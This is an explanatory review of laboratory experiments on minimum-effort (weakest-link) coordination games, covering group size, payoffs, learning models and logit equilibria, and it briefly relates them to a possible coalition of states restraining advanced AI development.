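# Minimum-effort coordination experiments: group size, gradual growth and what they imply for an AI restraint coalition

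## What is a minimum-effort game?

In a minimum-effort game, also called a weakest-link game, each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses. A higher minimum raises everyone's reward, but effort above the minimum lowers the reward of the player who makes it, so each player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. It is a coordination game, meaning that players gain by matching one another but can do so in more than one way. Most experimenters use the version from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990).

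All the players in a minimum-effort game agree on which outcome is best, and none could gain by departing from it. In the laboratory, pairs usually reach that outcome, but large groups usually end up with the worst one. This matters wherever one weak contribution can undo the rest. An agreement among states to limit the development of the most capable AI systems might be such a case, if a single state that continues development can cancel the benefit of the others' restraint.

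### The island of Anarchia

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link idea in 1983 with a story that Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) retell in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*. On the circular island of Anarchia, each citizen owns a wedge of land running from the centre to the sea. Storms threaten to flood the island. It has no government, so each citizen decides how high a dike to build on his own stretch of shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest section. A citizen who builds two metres while a neighbour builds one is protected only up to one metre.

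Flood protection on Anarchia is a public good, meaning that nobody on the island can be kept from enjoying it. Textbook theory usually assumes that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute, as when households pay into a fund for a park. Hirshleifer contrasted this summation case with two others. The amount of a best-shot good depends on the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, for example, one success may be enough for everybody. The amount of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount the whole community gets.

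The three rules create different temptations to free-ride, or enjoy the good while leaving others to provide it. Someone who holds back from a summation good still enjoys whatever the others contribute. With a best-shot good, everyone except the largest contributor can hold back and lose nothing. With a weakest-link good, such as the dikes on Anarchia, a citizen who skimps floods his own land along with everyone else's. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) therefore expected the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. However, their players moved in sequence, so someone who had already seen a high contribution could safely match it. Players who choose simultaneously don't have that reassurance.

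Other cases in the literature include a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship, the defence of a military front, and an orchestra in which one bad player spoils the concert. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, collects several of these and then objects to the original island story. He imagines a square island with two owners, each holding half. The more nervous owner can also build a wall along the inner boundary, enclosing his own land completely. He then pays for three sides' worth of dike instead of two, but his neighbour's low dike no longer exposes him to flooding, and the two owners can have different levels of protection. This criticism of the island example is fair, and it suggests a test for others. A situation has the weakest-link structure only as long as no member can buy adequate protection alone at a price worth paying.

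### The payoffs

In the standard form of the game, each player's payoff in a round is

**payoff = b × (group minimum) − c × (own effort) + K, with b > c > 0.**

The group minimum is the lowest effort any member chose in that round, including the player's own choice. Here b is the benefit of each unit of the group minimum, c is the cost of each unit of one's own effort, and K is a constant that keeps earnings from falling below zero. The coordination problem depends on both inequalities. If c were larger than b, raising effort would reduce a player's earnings even if everyone matched it, so all would choose the lowest level. If c were zero, choosing the highest effort could never reduce a player's earnings, so nobody would need to worry about what the others chose.

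Van Huyck and his co-authors let players choose a whole number from 1 to 7 and set b = 20, c = 10 and K = 60, in US cents. The formula then gives these payoffs:

| Own effort | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 | Min. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **2** | 60 | 80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| **3** | 50 | 70 | 90 | – | – | – | – |
| **4** | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | – | – | – |
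| **5** | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | – | – |
| **6** | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | – |
| **7** | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 |

A player picks a row, and the lowest choice in the group determines the column. The empty cells are impossible because the group minimum cannot be higher than the player's own effort. Some experimenters shift every payoff in the table by the same amount. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) subtracts 40 cents from every entry, so the best outcome pays 90 cents and the riskiest choice can lose 30 cents. The shift doesn't change the differences in payoff between choices.

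Suppose that eight people play and all choose 7. Each earns 20 × 7 − 10 × 7 + 60 = 130. If one of them drops to 3, the group minimum falls to 3 and that player earns 20 × 3 − 10 × 3 + 60 = 90. The other seven still pay for an effort of 7, so each earns 20 × 3 − 10 × 7 + 60 = 50. The player who dropped saves 40 in effort but loses 80 in benefit, ending up 40 worse off. Each of the others loses 80 and saves nothing. The group's total earnings fall from 1,040 to 440.

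### Seven equilibria, from best to worst

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only her own. Every common effort level in this game is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone in a group chooses 4 and earns 100. A player who goes up to 5 pays 10 more and leaves the minimum at 4, so she earns 90. A player who goes down to 3 saves 10 but lowers the minimum, which costs her 20, so she also earns 90. From any common effort level, a player loses c for each step up and b − c for each step down. (At 7 a player can only go down, and at 1 only up.) Game theorists call such equilibria strict because a player who changes her choice alone earns less.

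Unequal efforts cannot be an equilibrium, since anyone above the minimum would save money by lowering their effort to it. That leaves seven equilibria in which each player makes a single definite choice, and they lie along the diagonal of the table.

When everyone chooses the same effort e, each player earns (b − c) × e + K, or 10e + 60 with these numbers. Earnings rise from 70 at a common effort of 1 to 130 at 7, so every player ranks the seven outcomes in the same order. Everyone choosing 7 is the efficient equilibrium, and everyone choosing 1 is the worst. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that researchers have used "coordination failure" both for a group that reaches no equilibrium and for a group that settles on a worse equilibrium than it could have reached. Van Huyck and his co-authors used the second sense, which is the usual one in work on this game.

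Whether an effort level is an equilibrium depends only on what a player loses by changing effort alone, so two games can have the same seven equilibria even if players in one lose far more when someone else lowers their effort. Caparrós and colleagues also ran a harsher version of the game, which Feri and co-authors had introduced in 2010. Payoffs are the same as before when everyone chooses the same effort, but anyone above the group minimum earns nothing. In the example above, the player who dropped to 3 would still earn 90, while the seven who stayed at 7 would each earn 0 instead of 50.

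### Why this is no prisoner's dilemma

The best-known model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) orders the payoffs as T > R > P > S. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker" payoff). Each gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. A player does better by defecting whether the other cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). Two self-interested players therefore both defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

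The corresponding numbers for the minimum-effort game come from a pair who can choose only 7, the cooperative move, or 1. Both earn R = 130 if both choose 7 and P = 70 if both choose 1. If only one chooses 7, she gets S = 10 and her partner gets T = 70, which is 60 less than the partner would have earned by choosing 7. So a player who is sure that the others will choose 7 has no temptation to choose 1.

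A non-binding promise to cooperate does little in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. In the minimum-effort game, if everyone believes a promise, everyone wants to keep it. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) makes the same point about a closely related game, where the players need no binding agreement to reach the efficient outcome, but it is still unclear whether they will reach it.

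That related game is the stag hunt, which goes back to an example Rousseau gave in 1755. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, retells it in terms of effort. Each hunter divides his effort between hunting a stag with the others and catching rabbits alone. The lowest effort any hunter puts into the stag hunt determines the chance of getting the stag. The minimum-effort game is a stag hunt with seven levels of commitment instead of the two in the simplest version. Scholars of international relations call a model of the same type the security dilemma.

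### Choosing among the equilibria

A player who knows that there are seven equilibria still does not know which one the others expect. Crawford explains that the usual methods for narrowing down equilibria fail here because they test whether a player would want to leave an equilibrium that everybody already expects, and all seven pass. Economists use the term strategic uncertainty for this doubt about what others will do even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. Three criteria for choosing an equilibrium recur in the literature.

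Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium that gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, which here is everyone choosing 7. One argument for it draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The players know they would agree on 7 if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson do not find this wholly convincing, because it comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built the best-known general theory of equilibrium selection, ranked payoff dominance first, although they knew its justification was open to question.

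Under the maximin rule, also called security, a player makes the choice with the best worst case. An effort of 7 may bring as little as 10, while an effort of 1 brings 70 whatever the others do. A player who follows the rule therefore chooses 1, and a group of such players ends up in the worst equilibrium. The rule's weakness is that it ignores the size of the forgone prize, so the player would still choose 1 if the efficient equilibrium paid a thousand times as much.

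In a game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to make either choice. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the role of risk with a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if someone you cannot communicate with accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk.

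For the pair choosing between 7 and 1, neither effort is risk-dominant. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, an effort of 7 earns 130 or 10, an average of 70, and an effort of 1 earns 70 for certain. Theorists have not agreed on how to extend risk dominance to larger groups. Caparrós and colleagues assume that each of the other players is equally likely to choose any of the seven numbers. In their groups of eight, the chance that all seven others choose at least 2 is (6/7)⁷, or about 34 per cent. Going from 1 to 2 lowers a player's payoff by 10 for certain and adds 20 with that probability, an expected gain of less than 7. Each further step also takes away 10 but has a smaller expected gain, so under this assumption the risk-dominant outcome is for everyone to choose 1.

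According to Crawford, a player who chooses 7 under such doubt must see it as the obviously right choice and also think it likely that every other player finds it obvious and trusts the rest to find it so.

### Tacit play

The word "tacit" in the title of the 1990 paper refers to the conditions of play in the original experiments, where players could not communicate before or during the game. They knew the payoff table, chose at the same time, and usually stayed in the same group for five to ten rounds. Weber defines tacit coordination as trying to match what others do without knowing what they will do and without an agreement about it.

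After each round the experimenters normally announced only the group minimum, so past minimums were almost the only evidence a player had about the others. This evidence was rough. In a group of fifteen, a minimum of 1 could mean that fourteen people had chosen 7 and one had chosen 1, or that all fifteen had chosen 1.

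## How do groups of different sizes play it?

### Groups of 14 to 16

Van Huyck and colleagues put 14 to 16 people in each of their large groups. The players began with ten rounds of the standard game, called treatment A. In most sessions they then played treatment B, in which effort cost nothing, before returning to the original payoffs for five more rounds. Weber counts seven sessions, while Devetag and Ortmann count six and report that four of them included treatment B.

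Few players were pessimistic at the start. According to Crawford's *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (1997), 31 per cent chose 7 in the first round and only 2 per cent chose 1. The seven groups had about a hundred members in total, so 2 per cent is two people, and at most two groups can have started with a minimum of 1.

After the third round, every group had a minimum of 1. Weber adds that groups that had fallen this far could not raise their minimum again. Most players lowered their choices too. Camerer and Knez (2000) report in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* that by round ten at least 80 per cent of players were choosing 1 or 2.

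That leaves up to a fifth of the players still choosing 3 or more in round ten, and some of them may have done so deliberately. In a later experiment, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (*Leading to Efficient Coordination*, 2022) asked players each round what minimum they expected from the others, and found that many systematically chose more than that. A group with a low minimum can therefore still include many players who are willing to choose higher numbers.

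Treatment B helps to rule out confusion as the cause of the collapse. Once effort was free, the players moved quickly to the efficient outcome, so they evidently understood the payoff table. When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, the players ended up at the lowest effort level again. Their success in B probably did little to reassure them, because choosing 7 when effort is free doesn't show what a player will do when the same choice could cost her 60 cents.

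Good play sometimes carries over from one game to another. Camerer and Knez had pairs play the minimum-effort game, with effort costly throughout, and then a prisoner's dilemma. Among players who had reached the efficient outcome in the first game, 71 per cent chose the most cooperative action in the second. By comparison, 15 per cent of players did so when they first played the prisoner's dilemma, and 30 per cent when they began a second series of it. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters numbered the choices differently in the two games. The 71 per cent also covers only players whose pairs had coordinated well, and they may have been more trusting to begin with. Even so, these pairs had to take a risk on each other to reach the efficient outcome, and the large groups in treatment B did not.

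### Pairs

Van Huyck and colleagues also had people play in pairs. Some players kept the same partner throughout, and others got a new one at random each round.

Of the 14 fixed pairs, 12 reached the efficient equilibrium. Camerer and Knez note that both players chose 7 in the first round in only one pair, and that the other successful pairs took up to seven rounds to reach the equilibrium. Crawford (2013), in the lecture notes *Behavioral Economics*, attributes this gradual rise to "strategic teaching", in which a player accepts a loss now to lead a partner to a better outcome later.

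Suppose your partner chooses 4. You earn 100 cents if you also choose 4 but only 70 if you choose 7, so trying to teach her to choose 7 costs you 30 cents. If she moves up to 7 in the next round, you each earn 130 cents, 30 more than if you had both stayed at 4. That recovers the 30 cents you gave up, and every later round in which you both choose 7 is a gain.

Players who change partners every round cannot count on this return, because the person who has learned the lesson moves on to someone else. Crawford thinks the players in random pairs understood this. In the first round 37 per cent of them chose 7, close to the 31 per cent in the large groups. After that their choices changed only slowly, with no clear trend in either run, and their final results were moderately inefficient.

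The random pairs did not collapse as the large groups did because, as Crawford points out, a player's best choice when partners change depends on the median effort in the whole population. Each step up costs half of what it can bring, so it raises expected earnings whenever more than half of the possible partners are choosing that level or above. One cautious player hardly affects the median but can set the minimum for a large group.

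Playing in pairs was therefore enough to prevent the collapse, but players reached the highest effort level only when they also kept the same partner. Players in large groups and in random pairs made similar first-round choices, then diverged as they reacted to what they saw.

Pairs can do badly when the payoffs are less favourable. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player stag hunt that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran in 1992. The safe choice always paid 800 points. The risky choice paid 1,000 if the partner also made it and nothing otherwise. Partners changed between rounds, and coordination failure was widespread when players could not communicate. The risky choice is worth making only if you are more than 80 per cent sure that your partner will make it too. For a player in a pair choosing between 7 and 1 in the standard minimum-effort game, the threshold is only 50 per cent. The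 high success rate of pairs therefore applies to those who stay together and face payoffs like those of the 1990 experiment.

### From two players to sixteen

Weber collected results from several experiments with seven effort levels and recorded each group's minimum in the fifth round. The table gives the percentage of groups at each minimum.

| Group size | Number of groups | Min. 7 | Min. 6 | Min. 5 | Min. 4 | Min. 3 | Min. 2 | Min. 1 |
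|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 37 | 86 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **3** | 27 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 37 |
| **6** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| **8** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **9** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **14–16** | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The largest difference is between pairs and groups of three. By the fifth round, 32 of the 37 pairs had a minimum of 7, compared with 5 of the 27 groups of three. Groups of three are also the hardest to predict, since they ended at almost every level of the scale. Knez and Camerer, who later tested the prisoner's dilemma, ran twenty of these groups in *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory* (1994). Four of the twenty reached the efficient equilibrium, and in five everyone ended up choosing 1.

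Knez and Camerer also combined two groups into a larger one, which "always hurt". Weber attributes ten groups of six to them, the number that pairing up twenty groups of three would produce. If the groups of six came from these mergers, many of their members had already seen low minimums before the larger group began. Groups of six without that history might have done somewhat better than the table suggests.

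All 14 groups of eight or more had a minimum of 1, and none of the five groups of twelve that Weber ran as controls did any better. Devetag and Ortmann list several more experimenters who used the 1990 payoffs with 6 to 14 players and saw the same collapse, as did others who used slightly different payoffs or effort scales. The tendency is very strong, but nineteen groups are too few to show that success is impossible. If one large group in ten could succeed, all nineteen would fail about 14 per cent of the time. The table also stops at the fifth round and includes no groups of four, five or seven.

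Large size alone does not make a group's effort fall to the lowest level. In experiments that Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1991, nine players had payoffs that depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Crawford reports that all 12 of these runs stayed at their first-round median. This was usually below the best outcome, but effort did not fall to 1. However, Devetag and Ortmann point out that the median game also had different penalties for straying from the group. A player slightly off the median lost very little, while one far from it could lose money. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the penalties.

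### Do large groups always fail?

In 2006 Weber described tacit coordination on the efficient equilibrium as impossible for large groups. The same year, Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. They argued, without disputing the experiments, that the usual design combines several features that make failure likely, and that players do better when experimenters change those features.

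The most direct evidence concerns payoffs. Brandts and Cooper used five effort levels and raised the reward for the efficient equilibrium without changing the payoff from the lowest effort. More groups then coordinated well. Goeree and Holt found more efficient play when effort cost less, but their groups had only two or three players, so the result is weak evidence about a group of eight. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin in which players could choose among 101 effort levels instead of seven. The smaller steps let a player try a slightly higher effort at little cost, and efforts tended to rise gradually. But the players also had twice as many rounds, so it is unclear which change helped.

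In 1998, Berninghaus and Ehrhart ran groups of eight and mainly varied the number of rounds. One of six groups reached the efficient equilibrium in games of the usual 10 rounds, compared with three of six in games of 30 rounds and five of six in games of 90. Large groups can therefore succeed, even within ten rounds. Weber treated the study as a case in which the experimenters had changed the incentives. They had kept the total stakes the same, so players in the longer games earned less per round.

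A longer game could plausibly help, since players have more rounds to earn back what they lose by choosing high early on. Lower stakes might also make them more willing to experiment. To separate the two explanations, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023, *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*) ran 78 groups of four in Copenhagen. Groups played either 10 or 50 rounds, and payoffs per round were five times as high in half of the treatments as in the other half. Players saw only their own payoff and the group minimum.

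Neither the length of the game nor the size of the stakes made a difference. Three of the 38 groups that played the short game reached the efficient equilibrium, as did four of the 40 that played the long one. Four of 36 groups succeeded with low stakes and three of 42 with high stakes. In most groups, players began with middling effort and gradually reduced it. With this sample, Gärtner and colleagues had a better than 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Berninghaus and Ehrhart found between 10-round and 30-round games.

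The two experiments differed in what players did after the first round. In the earlier one, the player with the lowest effort was more likely to raise it when the game was long. In the Copenhagen experiment, players above the minimum lowered their effort to match it, however many rounds remained. Efforts rose again when Gärtner and colleagues put people into new groups, which suggests that players had lost confidence in their particular group more than in the game.

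The Copenhagen experiment did not repeat the original exactly. Berninghaus and Ehrhart let players revise their choice within a time limit, and if a player entered nothing, the computer repeated her choice from the round before. The Copenhagen players had no enforced time limit and could not revise their choices. Repeating the previous choice by default might slow a group's decline in effort, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in results. So far, the evidence that a long game helps comes from one set of eighteen groups, and a much larger experiment did not find the benefit.

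### The Danish groups

The most striking exception also comes from Copenhagen. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, which first appeared in 2010, Engelmann and Normann (2025) report that their groups frequently reached the efficient equilibrium, even with six members. They used standard payoffs and ten rounds, although in some treatments players saw everyone's effort, not just the minimum. By contrast, no group of six in Weber's table had a minimum above 3.

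One explanation is that Danes trust one another more. Gärtner and colleagues could examine this because their players, also students in Copenhagen, included both Danes and non-Danes. The Danes chose higher efforts in the first round, as in the earlier study, but groups with a larger share of Danes coordinated no better in the end. A player's score on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers, was the trait that best predicted both a high first choice and a good group outcome.

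The payoffs may not fully explain the poor results in the second Copenhagen study. Gärtner and colleagues expected Danish players to find the game easy, so they made it harder by reducing the benefit of each unit of minimum effort from 2 times the cost of effort to 1.5 times. But their groups were also smaller, which makes coordination easier, and a short calculation shows how far the two changes offset each other.

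Going up one level raises a member's expected payoff if the chance that every other member chooses at least the higher level is greater than c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit. This ratio is 1/2 under the standard payoffs and 2/3 under the harder ones. If the others choose independently and are all equally reliable, each of the three others in a group of four with the harder payoffs must be at least (2/3)^(1/3), or about 87 per cent, likely to choose that level. The figure is also about 87 per cent, or (1/2)^(1/5), for each of the five others in a group of six with the standard payoffs, and about 91 per cent for Berninghaus and Ehrhart's groups of eight.

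By this measure, the 78 groups of four had a task no harder than that of Engelmann and Normann's groups of six, and slightly easier than that of the German groups of eight. Only 9 per cent of the groups of four succeeded. Neither group size nor the ratio of benefit to cost can explain why they did so much worse. Other possible explanations include the feedback, the rules for entering choices and the mix of people who happened to sign up. Devetag and Ortmann had the same difficulty with the older literature, and judged in 2006 that a statistical meta-analysis was not yet possible, partly because experimenters changed too many things at once.

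Large groups do not always fail, and nobody can yet say with confidence which conditions produce the exceptions. But eight or more strangers who start together under the 1990 payoffs, play about ten rounds and see only the minimum will very probably fall to 1 within the first few rounds and stay there. The evidence that fixed pairs do better than larger groups is just as strong. Groups of three to six are much less predictable, and two studies in Copenhagen got different results for them.

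## Why does group size matter when the equilibria stay the same?

Adding players to a minimum-effort game does not change its equilibria, because a player who deviates alone loses the same amount in a group of any size. A group of sixteen has the same seven equilibria as a pair, with the same earnings per player at each. Yet pairs usually reach the best equilibrium, while large groups usually fall to the worst.

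Group size matters because players are uncertain about what the others will choose, and the list of equilibria doesn't capture this strategic uncertainty. Each additional player lowers the chance that everyone else will choose a high number.

### How sure a player has to be

The expected gain from raising effort by one step is b × P − c, where P is the chance that every other player chooses at least the higher level. The gain is positive only if P is above c/b, which is one half under the standard payoffs.

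The threshold for P is the same for a group of any size, but P itself depends on how many others have to reach the higher level. If each of the n − 1 others does so independently with probability q, then P = q^(n−1), and the step pays only if

**q^(n−1) > c/b, which means q > (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).**

The table shows the q a player needs under the standard payoffs. The last two columns are for a player who thinks each of the others is 90 per cent reliable.

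| Group size | q needed | Chance that all others match, if q = 0.90 | Expected gain from one step up, if q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.90 | +8.0 cents |
| **3** | 0.71 | 0.81 | +6.2 cents |
| **8** | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.4 cents |
| **12** | 0.94 | 0.31 | −3.7 cents |
| **16** | 0.95 | 0.21 | −5.9 cents |

In a pair, high effort and low effort have the same expected payoff if a player thinks her partner is as likely to hold back as not. In a group of sixteen, high effort is worthwhile only if she thinks each of the others has less than a 5 per cent chance of holding back. The required confidence rises most between two players and three, which is also where the results change most. Knez and Camerer gave another reason for that change in results, which is that in a pair each player only has to think about what her partner expects of her, but with a third player she also has to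 think about what the other two expect of each other.

The threshold determines when a step is worth taking given a player's beliefs, but not what those beliefs are. If players had worked through this reasoning before they began, first choices in the 1990 experiment should have been far lower in the large groups than in the pairs, but they were almost as high as in the random pairs. In the large groups, 31 per cent of players chose 7. If each player has that chance of choosing 7, the chance that fourteen others all do so is less than one in ten million. Some of the players who chose 7 may have been willing to earn less in one round in the hope that everyone else would choose it too, but many had probably not thought about what the size of the group implied and learned it only by playing.

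### Learning from the lowest number

Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, modelled how this learning proceeds, and he set out a simpler version two years later. In the first round, each player's effort is an average level, α, plus a personal deviation. After each announcement of the group minimum, every player adjusts by the same rule:

**new effort = β × (last group minimum) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + personal deviation**

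β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly players respond to the latest minimum. They move only part of the way toward it because one announcement is only part of what they know. The deviations average zero. They differ between players because people interpret the same announcement differently, and they shrink each round as players learn to predict one another.

Crawford estimates β = 0.25 for the large groups. If the last minimum was 4, then apart from any deviation, a player who chose 6 comes down to 5.5 and a player who chose 4 stays at 4. If nobody deviated after the first round, the minimum would stay at 4 in a group of any size, while everyone else gradually came down to it. But in the experiment, the minimum fell on 9 of the 13 occasions when it could still fall.

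The minimum falls when somebody chooses a number below the last minimum. If the player at 4 deviates by −1, she chooses 3, and everyone then sees a minimum of 3. An equal upward deviation by another player leaves that minimum unchanged. Deviations can therefore cancel out in the average and still lower the minimum, and the more players there are, the further below average the lowest choice is likely to be. With draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of three 0.85 and the lowest of fifteen 1.74. Each low minimum pulls down everyone's next choice, and the next round's deviations start from that lower level.

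Adding up these pulls over all the rounds gives roughly where a group ends:

**expected final effort = α + β × μ × S**

Here μ is the expected position of the lowest player in standard deviations (−1.74 for fifteen players), and S is the sum, over all rounds, of the spread in players' efforts. For the large groups, Crawford estimated α at 5.45 and thought it highly unlikely that S was below 10. With S at 10, the final effort is 5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10, or 1.10, so a group whose members begin above 5 on average ends close to 1. A larger S would lower the final effort further.

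Crawford compares the process to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone is there. All the members would like to start on time, but nobody likes waiting, so each tries to arrive just as the last colleague does. Because arrival times are hard to predict, people drift a little later each time. Eventually they can predict one another very well, but by then they have settled on a late start. They would have had no reason to drift if they had been able to predict one another from the beginning, and a smaller faculty would drift less.

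The same formula fits the random pairs, with the population's median effort in place of the minimum. The median of several draws equals the mean on average, so μ is zero and efforts should stay around their starting level, which Crawford estimated at 4.30. The pairs' efforts did show no trend. However, he estimated α and β from the same experiments that the model explains, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

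### Players who make mistakes

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, explain the effect of group size without following players from round to round. They assume that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. Under the logit rule they use, the probability of choosing an effort level is proportional to exp(expected payoff ÷ error parameter). Choices are almost random when the error parameter is very large, and players almost always choose the best option as it approaches zero.

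Each player's expected payoffs depend on how often the others choose each effort level, and the others are making mistakes too. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone's choice probabilities produce expected payoffs that lead, through the rule, back to the same probabilities. The minimum-effort game has only one such equilibrium for any given error parameter. If effort can take any value in a range, the equilibrium satisfies

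**error parameter × f′(e) = f(e) × [b × (1 − F(e))^(n−1) − c],**

where f(e) is how often players choose effort e, f′(e) is its slope, and F(e) is the share of choices at or below e. The expression in square brackets is the expected gain from a small step up, as in the threshold calculation. Higher efforts are more common as long as the chance that all the others are higher still exceeds c/b, and beyond that point they become rarer. With more players, this chance is smaller at every level, so efforts are lower.

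Which of the ordinary equilibria do players approach as their mistakes become rare? Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, answer this with a potential function. This is a single formula for the whole group. Whenever one player changes effort alone, it changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. For the minimum-effort game,

**potential = b × (group minimum) − c × (sum of all players' efforts).**

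If everyone chooses the same effort e, the potential equals (b − nc) × e. It is highest at the highest effort when b is greater than nc, and at the lowest effort when b is less than nc. As mistakes disappear, players end up at the equilibrium with the highest potential. With b/c = 2, that is the lowest-effort equilibrium, the worst one, in any group of three or more, while in a pair all seven equilibria have the same potential.

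The formula includes the shared benefit only once but includes everybody's costs. Suppose eight people move one at a time from a common effort of 1 to a common effort of 2. The first seven each lose 10 cents by moving, because the minimum is still 1. The eighth raises the minimum and gains 10 cents. These changes add up to −60 cents, which is b − nc, or 20 − 80. On the way back down, the first player to move loses 10 cents, and the other seven each gain 10 by following. In a group of eight, one mistake is therefore enough to make lowering effort profitable for the others, but it takes seven losing moves before anybody profits from raising it. In a pair, one losing move is enough in either direction.

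The potential function also accounts for the part of the 1990 experiment in which effort was free. With c at zero, b is greater than nc however many people play, and Goeree and Holt note that 96 per cent of players chose the highest effort by the last of those rounds. By the same condition, eight people would favour the efficient equilibrium only if each unit of the minimum paid more than eight times the cost of a unit of effort.

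*Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* (Li, Cong and Wang, 2018) finds the same dividing line for pairs without assuming that anyone calculates payoffs. In its model, successful strategies spread by reproduction, and mutations occasionally introduce new ones. High efforts prevail when c is less than half of b, and low efforts prevail when c is more than half.

### Changing the cost of effort

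If behavior depends on the sign of b − nc, changing the cost of effort should work like changing the number of players. Goeree and Holt tested this first with pairs. Students at the University of Virginia chose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and got a new partner in each of ten rounds. Each player earned one cent per unit of the pair's minimum effort and paid for each unit of their own effort, a quarter of a cent in three sessions and three-quarters of a cent in three others. Both versions have the same equilibria, so a theory in which players match the lowest effort they expect predicts no difference.

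Average efforts began near the midpoint of 140 in both versions and had clearly separated by the fifth round. In the last three rounds they averaged 159 when the cost of effort was low and 126 when it was high. The logit equilibrium gives 154 and 126, but Goeree and Holt had chosen the error parameter to fit these data, which accounts for some of the agreement.

They then used the same error parameter to predict what new groups of three would do. When effort cost half a cent, so that nc was greater than b, they predicted a final average of 129, and the session ended close to that. When effort cost a tenth of a cent, they predicted 154, but efforts climbed to the top of the range and stayed there after the seventh round. Each cost was tested in only one session of twelve people, but the low-cost session shows that three players can coordinate very well when effort costs little enough, even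 if they keep changing partners.

### Changing size and payoffs together

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested the threshold more directly, but in a different game, a repeated social dilemma in which each player cooperates or defects. Everyone earns $20 if all cooperate and $11 if all defect. Unlike in the minimum-effort game, a player always earns more in the current round by defecting. Cooperating cost $9 in some treatments and $1 in others.

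Cooperation is worthwhile because of later rounds. After every round there was a three-in-four chance of another, so a player could expect three more on average. Suppose she cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. She bears the cost of cooperating in the first round, and if all the others follow the same plan, she gains $9 in each later round, or $27 on average. For the plan to be worthwhile, the chance that all the others follow it must exceed 9/27 when cooperating costs $9, and 1/27 when it costs $1. If the others decide independently, the chance that each one follows it must exceed the (n − 1)th root of that figure.

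Boczoń and colleagues chose the group sizes so that this confidence was the same in quite different games. The table shows how often the 252 participants cooperated in the last five of twenty repeated games, with new partners in each game.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
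| **4** | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| **4** | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| **10** | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Going from two players to four at the same cost almost eliminated cooperation. That would not have happened if people had expected the others to either all cooperate or all defect. Boczoń and colleagues estimated a value of 0.03 from behaviour in later rounds, on a scale where 0 means that players expect the others to decide independently and 1 means that they expect them all to make the same choice. The threshold calculation's assumption of independence is therefore close to how their participants behaved.

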